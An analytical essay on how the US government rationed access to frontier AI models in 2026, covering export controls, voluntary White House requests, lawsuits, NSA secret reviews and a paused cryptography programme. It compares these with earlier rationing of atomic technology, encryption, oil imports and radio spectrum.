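That second argument rarely works. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit considered it in a case brought by Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the Commerce Department had put on its list of restricted foreign firms. The company lost its request for a temporary order because it could not show that the department had violated a clear command in the statute.

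Someone challenging the June controls could have argued, in line with the department's earlier opinions, that using a model over the internet is not an export. But a new interpretation of a vague law is not necessarily a clear violation of it, so the challenger might well have lost.

On 24 June, Hale (2026) reported in *'Way out of line'* a lawsuit against the government over the order that had led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Hale called it an executive order, but it was an export-control letter from Lutnick. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, which left little for a court to undo.

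### Challenging a request

OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 would have been even harder to challenge, because there was no order for a judge to cancel. The White House's insistence that the process is voluntary is also a useful legal defence, as is the clause in the June executive order that says the order can't be enforced in court.

Judges do sometimes find that a request the government calls voluntary is coercive. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The state said it was only giving advice, but the Supreme Court ruled that this was censorship because the distributors had good reason to treat the lists as orders.

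A developer could argue that a White House request works the same way, especially one made two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's best model. But that case was about books, and it isn't clear that courts would give the sale of an AI model the same protection. The developer would also have to testify that it complied out of fear. In OpenAI's case, the government's lawyers would quote the company's own milder explanation.

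### Months in court, weeks of restriction

The restrictions of June 2026 ended within three weeks, long before a court could have given a final ruling on them.

| Step in the Pentagon cases | Days after Anthropic sued |
|---|---|
| California court temporarily blocks the measures | 17 |
| D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the designation | 30 |
| California court's main ruling | 171 |
| D.C. Circuit's ruling | 200 |

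Only the temporary order in California came within weeks, arriving 27 days after the original ban, including the ten days Anthropic needed to file its suits. At the same pace, an order against the June controls would have arrived on 9 July, nine days after they ended. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days despite agreeing to expedite the case.

A late victory is worth little to a developer because developers usually can't recover lost sales from the federal government. Suppose a restriction costs a developer $1 billion a month, and a lawsuit has a one in three chance of ending it after 27 days. If the restriction would have ended after 18 days anyway, the suit saves nothing. If it would have lasted six months, the suit saves about $1.7 billion on average, far more than the lawyers would charge.

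Lawsuits are therefore a much greater threat to long restrictions than to short ones. Officials can also lift a restriction just before a judge rules on it, though courts may still hear the case if the restriction was too brief to litigate and the same plaintiff is likely to face it again. The June controls were brief enough, but after Anthropic had settled its differences with the Commerce Department, a judge might have doubted that the company would face them again.

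### The suit to publish the framework

On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued the Commerce and Treasury departments, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy to obtain the unpublished framework for reviewing AI models. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group also wants the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the framework. The group asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which could force the government to answer before the case is over.

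The suit avoids most of the obstacles an excluded company would face. It relies on the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone may request government records without explaining why they want them. Protect Democracy doesn't have to show that the framework injured it or that anybody obeyed it. The government can still withhold properly classified information, confidential business information and some internal deliberations, so even if Protect Democracy wins, it might get a heavily redacted document. The framework was still secret six weeks after the suit began.

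Allen objects that officials set up the process without "legal authority of any kind". The objection is serious if companies can't safely refuse, but weaker if the process really is voluntary, because officials need no special authority to ask a company a question.

Publishing the documents would not put anyone on a partner list, but it might show that officials, rather than the developer, had rejected a company. The bank in the earlier example would need that evidence to bring its own case.

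### Why companies rarely sue

A company that sues the government also loses goodwill. A developer that sues the Commerce Department this year may need its approval for a new model next year. A bank that wants to be on a list has even less reason to accuse the officials who might add it.

Clearinghouse's list of filings in the D.C. Circuit is consistent with this. Retired officers, former judges and Catholic theologians all filed briefs for Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google did so "in their personal capacities", and four technology trade associations filed together, which makes it harder to punish any one company. No competing developer filed in its own name. Fear may have been a reason, but OpenAI also stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, since it announced its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic was losing its place there.

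Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can sue one part of the government and still work with others. On 17 April, less than six weeks after Anthropic sued, Amodei had talks about Mythos with senior White House officials, which the company called "productive and constructive". News reports around that time said the NSA had begun using the model. But the government wanted Mythos badly, and a start-up with an ordinary product would have less protection against officials who resented its lawsuit.

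### Do lawsuits make a scheme more or less stable?

Anthropic's cases have so far created a lot of uncertainty. For months, one designation was blocked while another, about the same product, remained in force, and military contractors had to work out what that meant. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping entirely would go well beyond what the D.C. Circuit had approved. Both rulings could face years of appeals.

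But the litigation has settled that Hegseth's order against all commerce with Anthropic had no basis in any statute. The government's lawyers conceded this and stopped defending the order. The government also appealed Lin's first order without asking for an emergency suspension. Any officials who still want to cut a developer off from its private customers would now have to find a different legal power. Private bargaining would probably not have produced such a clear limit, because Anthropic's negotiators were discussing the terms of one contract.

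A ruling can make a scheme stable even if it is unfair. If the D.C. Circuit's decision survives, other suppliers will know they are unlikely to win a similar case, and fewer will sue. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk a designation of its own. The exclusion could then last because suppliers had given up fighting it, even if they still thought it was wrong.

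## The government as an interested party

Officials may want something from a powerful model themselves, which gives them their own reasons to change a rationing scheme. The Pentagon, for example, excluded Anthropic after a quarrel over how the Pentagon could use Claude, so it was deciding a dispute in which it had a stake. The argument's five premises leave this possibility out, since they cover companies fighting over access but treat officials only as the people who grant it.

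### What officials may want

The government is a very large customer for AI. Richmond reports in *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* that the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $58.5 billion for AI and for linking the armed forces' command systems. Of this, $46 billion would go towards a "sovereign AI Arsenal" and putting frontier models on the department's own platform. These models run on scarce chips, so a customer this big has a reason to deny access even to harmless users. In the spring, the White House objected to a wider release of Mythos partly because it doubted that Anthropic could supply both the government and the additional users.

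Intelligence agencies also have an interest in some software flaws staying unrepaired. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and its spies can use a flaw only until someone repairs it. The NSA's director also decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the June executive order. The agency could ask for a delay to protect the public or to keep a spying tool to itself for longer, and outsiders could not tell which.

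The government's concern about danger to the public is at least partly sincere. Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the head of the NSA had reported that Mythos 5 got into almost all of the agency's cyber systems within several hours. The break-in was a controlled test, according to Chomsky's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*. This is a second-hand account of a secret exercise, but an official who heard it from the head of the NSA would have had good reason to worry. But the administration has also proposed cutting $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in 2027, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). If officials cared only about cyberattacks, they would probably not propose cutting the agency that helps hospitals and power companies defend themselves.

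Officials may also want leverage over companies. The Stimson Center warns that they can use model reviews and export controls to discipline a firm that displeases them. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) gives examples of what pleases them. Mark Zuckerberg gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund and put a Trump loyalist on Meta's board, and Meta helped pay for the new White House ballroom. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, became the largest donor to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Anthropic did nothing similar, and in March Amodei told his staff that this was one of the real reasons for the administration's hostility. He later apologised for the message's tone, but Kahn thinks he was probably right.

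Donors have not always got what they wanted from the government. Zuckerberg failed to get it to drop its antitrust case against Meta. In June an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and that no other model had reached that level. Less than two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI's president was a generous donor. A government that mainly wanted to protect the public would have done the same. However, OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received a legal order. Political favour may affect how officials restrict a company more than whether they do. But Fable was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not, which could also explain why Anthropic was treated more harshly.

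Different parts of the government want different things. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a June interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ball pointed out that the NSA kept its contract with Anthropic even though it belongs to the Pentagon, which had banned the company. According to press reports he cited, the NSA had accepted the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that led to the ban. A developer that reaches an understanding with one office therefore can't count on the others to respect it.

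### Promises that officials would gain by breaking

Officials can also have a commitment problem, because they may later benefit from breaking a promise to a company. Anyone who can add a company to a list can usually remove it, as Lutnick's letter about Mythos 5 showed.

Suppose officials promise a developer that it may sell its next model freely if it shows them the model first. They test it and conclude that six months of exclusive use would be worth $100 million to the armed forces. Breaking the promise would make every developer less cooperative, which officials count as a loss of $300 million, so they keep their word. If the six months of exclusive use were worth $1 billion, they would break the promise.

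The value of cooperation may grow too. A government that expects even better models next year needs the developers' goodwill more, and if losing it would now cost $3 billion, officials keep the promise after all. They have the strongest reason to break it when they think they will no longer need the developers, because the current model will bring a permanent military lead or can build its own successors in government data centres. A developer can stop complying for a similar reason, when it sees a chance of a permanent lead.

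Ball saw a promise of this kind fail. America's AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy, aimed to get the rest of the world to adopt American AI. Ball was its main staff author. People abroad, especially in Europe, told him they feared the Americans would turn the models off if they got angry, and he and others assured them this would not happen. Eleven months later, the export controls on Fable and Mythos covered every foreign user, and Ball said the administration had "basically" confirmed those fears. His assurances were not a treaty, and Lutnick may never have heard of them. That makes such promises even weaker, because one official may have to keep a promise that another made.

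Access that officials can withdraw is also worth less to the user. Suppose a hospital group would have to spend $10 million to rebuild its security around a model, and would get $15 million in benefits if it kept its access. If it sees a 40% chance of losing the model before it gets any benefit, its expected benefit is only $9 million, which is less than the project would cost. The group has little reason to lobby for a place on the list, though it may lobby for a law that protects users from losing access. This weakens premise 4 a little, because a more powerful model doesn't make access much more valuable if officials also become more likely to take it away.

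### Giving up the power to take over

In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that ordinary companies develop advanced AI, while governments set rules for responsible development and people around the world could own shares in the companies. To make their promises more believable, states such as the US could give up some of their current options to commandeer or expropriate AI companies. Bostrom offered the plan as a worked-out option to compare with others, and did not claim great confidence in it.

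Mowshowitz replied that such promises would not hold, because the plan assumes governments will keep obeying the law. He gave the example of the chip maker Intel, where in August 2025 the government turned grants awarded to the company into payment for about a tenth of its shares. He asked why anyone would trust a government not to nationalise AI companies while AI was advancing rapidly, and mocked the idea that the losers could sue.

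The Intel example supports only part of this. Intel agreed to the deal and got its money, so the government changed the terms of a bargain rather than confiscating a company. Lawsuits can also work, since a judge blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic within weeks. But Mowshowitz was writing about an emergency, when judges are most inclined to defer to officials, and Congress can repeal any law in which it gives up a power. Bostrom's proposal would probably make a takeover slower and more costly. That could stop officials who want a better price or priority access, but it would do little to stop those who believe the country's survival depends on the model.

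Ball relies less on law. He concedes that the Defense Production Act of 1950 could let the government claim computing power ahead of other customers, and his own Action Plan alludes to the military commandeering the country's data centres in a crisis. He expects the government to hold back because it and the AI companies need each other. If every bank, university and industry uses the best models, they too will have a stake in preventing a seizure. On this view, rationing makes a seizure easier, because a model with only a hundred approved users has few defenders.

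### Ball's warning about secret testing

Ball objected to the June executive order because intelligence agencies would mostly run its voluntary testing programme and most of the details would be classified. He feared "a potentially very bad future where access to frontier models is gated" and the public doesn't know what the best models can do.

Ball's two main reasons were that a government monopoly on the best AI would threaten civil liberties, which he said he would think whoever was president, and that secrecy would lead to worse decisions. He compared society to a computer with many processors, because many people work out how to deal with a new technology at the same time. A closed process loses most of that effort. He estimated that about 20 people were improvising the new system and that 15 of them knew little about AI. He didn't blame them, but he wanted the public and Congress to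 take part.

Ball was about to join OpenAI when he said this, and he now works there. OpenAI makes money by selling its models widely, so the warning suits his employer. But he had already criticised the order when Trump signed it, and OpenAI did not review the interview before it came out.

Later reporting gave him some support. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He adds that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He doesn't name the models or say whether their developers objected. If he is right, companies had less freedom to choose their own customers this autumn than it appeared, because officials had already decided whether some models would reach any customers.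 His account would also be hard to reconcile with the White House's statement in July that companies neither need nor get its permission.

Secrecy can make rationing look stable, because a bank can't lobby for access to a model it has never heard of and a trade association can't campaign against an unannounced refusal. This removes most of the contestants in premise 3, but only while the secrecy lasts.

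### The request to stop code-breaking research

One such secret came out around the start of December. Encryption protects bank payments and private messages with mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics, and both companies told the government. VandeHei reports that the private discussions went back to the summer and also involved Google, to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it.

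Faisal (2026) reports that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt cryptography research and then limit it to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). This was again a request, with no known legal order behind it.

The companies seem to have complied. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused the work. According to *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's research had been on hold since October, Google's nearly stopped in November, and news of OpenAI's pause appeared on 30 November. VandeHei is less sure that every company stopped.

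On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement that neither announced nor denied a pause (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings, were keeping their methods secret and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They also argued against the request without mentioning it. Citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, they wrote that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

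The NSA was no more direct. On 8 December it said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (*US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

OpenAI had behaved in much the same way over GPT-5.6, when it did what officials asked but publicly disagreed with them. The cryptography request is a weak test of obedience, though, because pausing one line of research doesn't reduce a developer's immediate sales. The companies also had their own reasons to be careful, since they rely on the same encryption as everyone else and are hurrying to replace it in their own systems by the middle of 2027. A request to keep their best models off the market for a year would be a much stronger test.

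The rules that the NSA is now considering would be a heavier burden on the companies. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, they include government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limits on what commercial users can do and a requirement to show the NSA any significant finding first. Clearances are generally available only to American citizens, so that rule could shut out some of the companies' own researchers. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that by 7 December, large technology companies and independent experts were insisting that such controls would harm national security. The request had stayed out of public view for weeks, and the dispute over rules began within days of its disclosure.

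The NSA's code-breakers could benefit from a first look because they could use a weakness before anyone repaired it. On 2 December, however, the agency publicly urged a faster move to new encryption, sooner than the companies had expected. That is good evidence that it wanted to protect the public, but it is not conclusive. At least two companies already knew of the weaknesses and rumours were spreading, so the NSA could hardly have kept them secret for long.

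The companies had reported the weaknesses voluntarily. If a report like this leads to new restrictions, the next developer has a reason to report later or not to look for weaknesses. Under a mandatory first look, the government could punish late reports, but it can't make a company search for problems it would rather not find.

Officials can also use companies' earlier voluntary promises to put pressure on them. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responded to the joint statement by saying that AI companies must act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the White House circulated his words alongside the companies' own. The Accord has no legal force, but a signatory that refuses a request must explain why it isn't breaking its word.

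### How privileges buy loyalty

A company with a valuable privilege has something to lose. In their 2009 book *Violence and Social Orders*, Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast argued that for most of history, rulers kept the peace by giving powerful groups exclusive rights, such as a monopoly on some branch of trade. Fighting would have destroyed the profits from these rights, so the groups had good reason to support the ruler.

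Under the theory, discretionary rationing could become more stable as models improve, because approved companies would have more to lose by defying officials. Suppose a company's place on the approved list is worth $100 million. If it openly defies officials, it has a 50% chance of winning better terms worth another $20 million and a 50% chance of losing its place. Defiance brings an average gain of $10 million and an average loss of $50 million, so the company is $40 million better off staying loyal. If a stronger model multiplies these dollar values by ten, the company is $400 million better off staying loyal.

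Companies behaved much like this in 2026. After the government shut down Fable, a person familiar with the matter told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." OpenAI then held back GPT-5.6 under a process it said should not last. According to Kahn, even Anthropic hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm known for its skill in dealing with Trump's circle, recruited former Trump officials, and added a former Republican senator to its national security advisory board. Amodei stepped back from the talks during the Fable dispute and let colleagues lead. The government lifted the controls before the end of the month, though Anthropic had also strengthened its safeguards by then.

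The threat of losing a place works only if officials drop loyal companies less often than defiant ones. Suppose a place is worth $1 billion, and a defiant company has an 80% chance of losing it while a loyal one has a 30% chance. Defiance then costs $500 million on average, because it raises the chance of losing the place by 50 percentage points. If officials dropped both kinds of company equally often, defiance would cost nothing. In the theory, rulers reward loyalty because they need their supporters. The American government needs the few companies that can build frontier models, but it can easily do without any particular bank that uses them. Developers therefore have better reason than customers to expect a reward for their loyalty.

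Officials who reward loyalty may also make worse decisions about safety. They may give a dangerous model to a donor before a hospital that needs it more, and companies may stop giving them unwelcome information. Politics can also affect whose technical advice counts. When Katie Moussouris disputed the danger of the Fable bypass, Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, attacked Anthropic for choosing her as an expert, citing the pronouns she listed online and a hat she wore supporting Democrats. Neither detail was relevant to whether she was right, and Budowich no longer spoke for the government.

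### Who could still upset the arrangement

A better model makes companies on the list more loyal, but it gives companies left off the list more reason to fight the rationing, because they have no place to lose.

In North, Wallis and Weingast's theory, rulers grant privileges to the groups that could cause the most trouble. Officials could do the same by adding the most powerful outsiders to the list of approved users, but each addition may make every place on the list less valuable. Suppose ten approved banks each gain $100 million because their competitors lack the model. If officials admit another forty and the total gain stays the same, each bank gets only $20 million and has much less to lose by defying them. Lengthening the list therefore reduces opposition from outsiders but weakens the loyalty of members.

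The United States also doesn't fit the theory neatly. North and his co-authors classed it as an "open-access order", a society in which almost anyone can start a company or a political movement and challenge those in power. Excluded firms can go to court, fund candidates and talk to journalists, so they are harder to ignore than outsiders in most of the societies the theory describes. Foreign customers have no vote in American elections but can switch to Chinese models, as the Stimson Center expects some countries to do after the June controls.

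An election could upset the bargain. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a privilege that depends on his goodwill becomes less valuable as that date approaches. A company that loses its place in late 2028 might get it back within months, and one that gave heavily to Trump's super PAC might fall out of favor with his successor. Companies can prepare by building ties with both parties. Anthropic had hired several outgoing Biden officials before it began recruiting people who had worked for Trump.

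## Earlier attempts to ration a valuable technology or resource

The rationing of AI models began only in April 2026, so nobody knows whether it would survive a new president or a new leader in the industry. Older American schemes to ration atomic weapons technology, encryption software, imported oil and radio frequencies ran for years, and their endings are known. For each, it helps to ask how valuable the rationed good was, whom the scheme excluded, what they could do about it, what kept the scheme going and how it ended.

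### Atomic weapons

Atomic weapons look like the best counterexample to the claim that rationing is less stable when the rationed thing is more valuable. Few technologies have mattered more, yet no American company or private citizen has ever owned an atomic bomb.

The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, set up a civilian commission to own the country's fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that make a bomb explode) and the plants that produced it. The act also made all information about designing and making atomic weapons legally secret from the start, even a design someone worked out from library books, unless the government declassified it.

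Despite the enormous national stakes, American companies had little reason to fight government control of nuclear technology, because any one company stood to gain little from ending it. They could sell bombs only to the government, which already hired them to run its plants. Nuclear power was a more promising business, but Congress opened it to private companies in 1954 largely because the Eisenhower administration wanted a civilian industry. Accidents at research reactors made companies reluctant to enter, and in 1957 Congress had to limit what they would pay after a disaster.

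Other governments had much more to gain. Britain had given scientists and technology to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and President Roosevelt had agreed to keep sharing nuclear technology with Britain after the war. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the sharing. Its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, told Winston Churchill in 1952 that Congress would not have passed it if senators had seen the wartime agreement. Dean Ball's assurances to foreign buyers of American AI failed in much the same way as Roosevelt's.

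Britain could not vote against the act or challenge it in an American court, but it had physicists who had worked on the American bomb. It tested its own bomb in October 1952, six years after the act became law. The Soviet Union, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, had tested one in 1949. Canada had also taken part in the wartime programme and lost access in 1946, but it never built a bomb, perhaps because it expected the United States to defend it.

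Congress changed the law in 1958, and the United States and Britain resumed sharing nuclear weapons information that summer. By then Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and had hosted American nuclear bombers for a decade. The new law allowed help with weapon design only for allies that had already made substantial progress by themselves. Britain regained access because it had built its own weapons after being excluded.

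The US government found it easier to control nuclear material than knowledge of how to build a bomb. In 1979 it obtained a court order to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article in which the activist Howard Morland used public sources to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. Readers still could not build a bomb, because they had no plutonium or enriched uranium.

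### Encryption software

In the early 1990s, American law treated encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. But encryption needs no rare material. The mathematics was already public, and a good programmer anywhere could turn it into software.

In practice, American companies could easily export encryption products only if they used weak keys, usually 40 bits long. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number an attacker may have to try. In 1995 a French computer scientist took eight days to break a message that Netscape's browser had protected with a 40-bit key.

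Demand for strong encryption grew quickly with the World Wide Web, because online shops and banks needed security that customers could trust. US export controls kept American companies from selling strong encryption to a growing foreign market, but foreign customers could buy it from companies in other countries. American companies lobbied Congress, where a bill to remove most of the controls attracted wide support but never became law. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP spread over the internet after 1991, and a university press later printed its source code as a book, since the controls did not cover printed text.

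Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, sued the government over rules that required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence before publishing an encryption program he had written. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. An appeals panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999, more than four years after he had sued. The full appeals court then decided to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing took place.

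The government relaxed the controls in stages:

- In 1996 it moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export rules. Companies could export 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way for the government to recover them.
- In 1998 it dropped that condition. The same year, a civil liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, built a machine for $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days.
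- In January 2000 it let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review.

Of the four cases, this one fits the argument best. Strong encryption became more valuable, more people challenged the rules, and the government relaxed them even though its law enforcement and intelligence agencies still wanted access to encrypted messages. But the rise in value may have mattered less than how easily people could get strong encryption elsewhere. If the software had required something as scarce as plutonium, foreign shops and banks would have wanted it just as much but could not have bought it from someone else. The effect of Bernstein's lawsuit is also uncertain, because industry was pressing the government at the same time and the government changed the rules without a final ruling against it.

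### Oil import quotas

In the 1950s foreign oil was much cheaper than American oil. The government wanted to limit imports so that American companies would keep drilling and the country would have enough oil in a war. Like the White House in 2026, it began by asking companies to cooperate.

The voluntary oil import quotas of 1957 lasted less than two years. *The Mandatory Oil Import Quota Program* (Cicchetti and Gillen, 1973) notes that many companies ignored them, since the scheme had almost no means of enforcement. Companies that had never imported oil asked for quotas, and existing importers asked for more. Granting all these requests would have more than doubled imports. The quotas also covered only crude oil, so companies imported partly refined oil instead, and those imports rose by 6,700% between 1957 and 1958.

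President Eisenhower made oil import quotas compulsory in March 1959, using a trade law that allowed import limits for national security. East of the Rocky Mountains, the government at first capped most imports at 9% of demand, and from 1962 at 12.2% of domestic production. It gave refiners the rights to import crude oil without charging for them. These rights were worth roughly the difference between the foreign and domestic prices, which the U.S. Tariff Commission, in *World Oil Developments and U.S. Oil Import Policies* (1973), estimated at $1.00 to $1.20 a barrel in mid-1972.

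Small refiners could import more oil relative to their size. Under the 1969 scale, a refinery east of the Rockies that processed 10,000 barrels a day could import 1,950 of them, or 19.5%. One that processed 200,000 barrels could import 12,050, or about 6%. At $1.20 a barrel, the small refinery's import rights would have been worth about $850,000 a year. An inland refinery that could not use foreign oil could swap its rights for American oil but was not allowed to sell them. One explanation the Tariff Commission cites for this ban is that politicians did not want to admit publicly that the rights were worth so much.

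Other groups soon obtained exemptions. Oil that arrived overland did not count against the quotas, because Canada and Mexico were safe suppliers. Mexican oil therefore went by tanker to Brownsville, Texas, where trucks drove it into Mexico and back so that it counted as an overland import. It then continued by sea to the East Coast. Petrochemical companies began receiving import rights in 1965. A plant that turned 51% of its raw materials into petrochemicals qualified for rights based on all the raw materials it used, while a plant at 49% did not qualify as a petrochemical plant. Refineries in Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands got special terms, as did producers of low-sulphur fuel.

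Presidents issued 24 proclamations on the programme in 14 years. An appeals board at first corrected errors and helped companies in hardship. It later gained wider powers to grant extra imports, and critics complained that it gave only vague reasons for its decisions. Companies lobbied despite the published formulas, because they could ask for a new formula or an exception to the old one.

Cicchetti and Gillen estimated that the programme cost the economy $3.5 billion in 1970, because domestic oil was expensive to produce and consumers went without oil they would have bought at a lower price. Consumers also paid $7.4 billion more than they would have at foreign prices, and most of that money went to oil companies. Part of the extra $7.4 billion was due to state limits on oil production and a law requiring American ships on domestic routes, rather than the quotas.

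The $7.4 billion came to about $36 for each American, too little for most people to organise against. According to Bohi and Russell's *Continuity and Change in Oil Import Policy*, a main reason the programme lasted was that it gave something to almost every organised interest, including small refiners, oil producers, chemical companies and north-eastern power companies. The large international oil companies had imported most of the oil before the quotas. Despite their wealth and large stake in the outcome, they lost nearly every dispute because they had to share a limited supply with newcomers.

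The quotas also survived in 1970, when President Nixon kept them despite a cabinet task force's February recommendation to replace them with a tariff. The tariff would have sent much of the value of the import rights to the Treasury. Philip Areeda, who directed the task force's staff, had met Nixon the previous November. Areeda's *Notes on a Meeting of the Cabinet Task Force* contrasted free markets with "special deals from government to a favored few". The secretaries of the interior and commerce and the head of the Federal Power Commission dissented from the recommendation. Their *Minority Report*, which the U.S. State Department later published, argued that the quotas had worked and only their administration needed improvement. They warned that a tariff would harm 1.2 million workers and 31 oil and gas states.

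President Nixon ended the oil import quotas in April 1973, when they were no longer worth much. American production could not keep up with demand, and foreign oil cost about as much as American oil. By the middle of the year, oil from the Persian Gulf cost about a dollar a barrel more. The new system charged a fee on imports but exempted some oil imported by companies with old quotas, under terms due to run until 1980.

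This history doesn't fit the argument well. The limit on imports lasted while the potential gain was large and ended once that gain had almost disappeared. The division of the imports was much less stable, because companies kept gaining by having it changed.

### Radio licences

Two stations that broadcast on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so someone has to decide who may use each frequency. From 1927 the US government gave licences away and held hearings to choose between competing applicants. Officials asked which would best serve the "public interest", a standard vague enough to leave them wide discretion.

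Applicants for spectrum licenses spent money on lawyers, engineers and lobbying. *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (Kwerel and Strack, 2001) describes most of this spending as waste, since it helped an applicant win but produced nothing for the public. Economists had proposed auctions since the 1950s. In an auction, a company improves its chances by bidding more, and the winning bid goes to the Treasury.

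Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, suggests one reason why Congress waited until 1993 to allow auctions of spectrum licences. The Constitution limits the government's power to tell broadcasters what to air, but a station that needs officials to give it a valuable licence has a reason to please them. Politicians would have lost this influence if licences had gone to the highest bidder. An official who decides which companies may use a frontier model could value that discretion for the same reason.

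In the early 1980s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had more than 1,400 mobile phone licences to award, and separate hearings for so many would have taken years. It asked Congress for permission to hold auctions or lotteries, and Congress allowed only lotteries. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for the 1,408 licences it awarded by lottery between 1984 and 1989. Applicants had to show that they could build a phone network, so specialised firms prepared engineering plans and financial documents for thousands of people who had no intention of building one.

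Hazlett estimates the wasted spending at $500 million to $1 billion, or roughly $1,250 to $2,500 per application. With about 284 applications for each licence, an application costing $2,500 was worth making, on average, if the licence was worth more than about $710,000. Some winners made tens of millions of dollars. Applicants couldn't improve their odds by lobbying an official, but because the licences were free, they still had a reason to spend money trying to win one.

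The FCC's first auction opened on 25 July 1994. Companies bid $617 million for ten national paging licences in five days, and by April 1996 winning bids in all the auctions had passed $20 billion. In *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study for the Congressional Budget Office, Bazelon, Beider and Moore judged that auctions had probably cost both companies and the government less than hearings or lotteries. But the FCC let small businesses pay for some licences over ten years, and several bid more than they could afford. One of them, Pocket Communications, sought bankruptcy protection while owing the government $1.3 billion.

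Auctions gave companies less reason to lobby over who got a particular licence, but they could still lobby over the auction rules. Congress exempted ordinary radio and television licences from the early auctions, and later exempted the digital television licences that existing broadcasters received. Companies renewing a licence did not have to bid either. Kwerel and Strack, who worked at the FCC, make a convincing case that auctions reduce waste, but they argue from incentives and give no figures for lobbying before and after 1994. Total spending on influence may therefore have fallen by less than they suggest.

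### Why some schemes held

Most of the schemes limited the supply of something physical:

| | Atomic weapons | Encryption | Oil imports | Radio | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Fissile material | None | Ports and pipelines | Frequencies | Chips and data centres |
| Private market | Almost none | Small, then large | Large | Large | Large |
| Legal basis | Specific statute | Export law | Trade law, after a voluntary start | Specific statute | Mostly voluntary, with export law in reserve |
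| Possible suppliers | At first, one government | Any good programmer | Many importers | One government | Three leading American companies, with others close behind |
| Alternative for the excluded | Years of work on their own bomb | Foreign or free software | Dearer American oil | Buying a licence from its holder | An older or open-weight model |

The success of earlier rationing seems to have depended most on whether governments could detect the movement or use of what they were rationing. Customs officers can inspect a tanker, and regulators can locate a radio transmitter whenever someone uses it, but a copy of an encryption program can cross a border unnoticed.

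Oil is the best test of how much a legal obligation strengthens rationing, because the government rationed oil among many of the same companies with and without one. Voluntary quotas failed within two years, while compulsory ones lasted for 14. The compulsory programme also covered refined products and gave newcomers a share, so enforcement was not the only improvement. The encryption rules were also backed by statute, but they still failed once customers had good alternatives.

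Control of oil and radio survived large private markets, but those markets produced constant fights over who got what. American companies barely fought over the bomb because they had no market for it and expected to gain very little. The argument concerns what the contestants expect to gain, so the bomb is a weaker counterexample than it first appears.

Whether excluded parties had alternatives helps to explain how they responded. Britain and the foreign buyers of encryption bypassed the restrictions because they could get what they wanted without American permission. Oil refiners and would-be phone companies had no such alternative, so they asked officials for a share. Bypassing a scheme makes it ineffective, but asking for a share may even strengthen it, because everyone who gets one then has a reason to defend the scheme.

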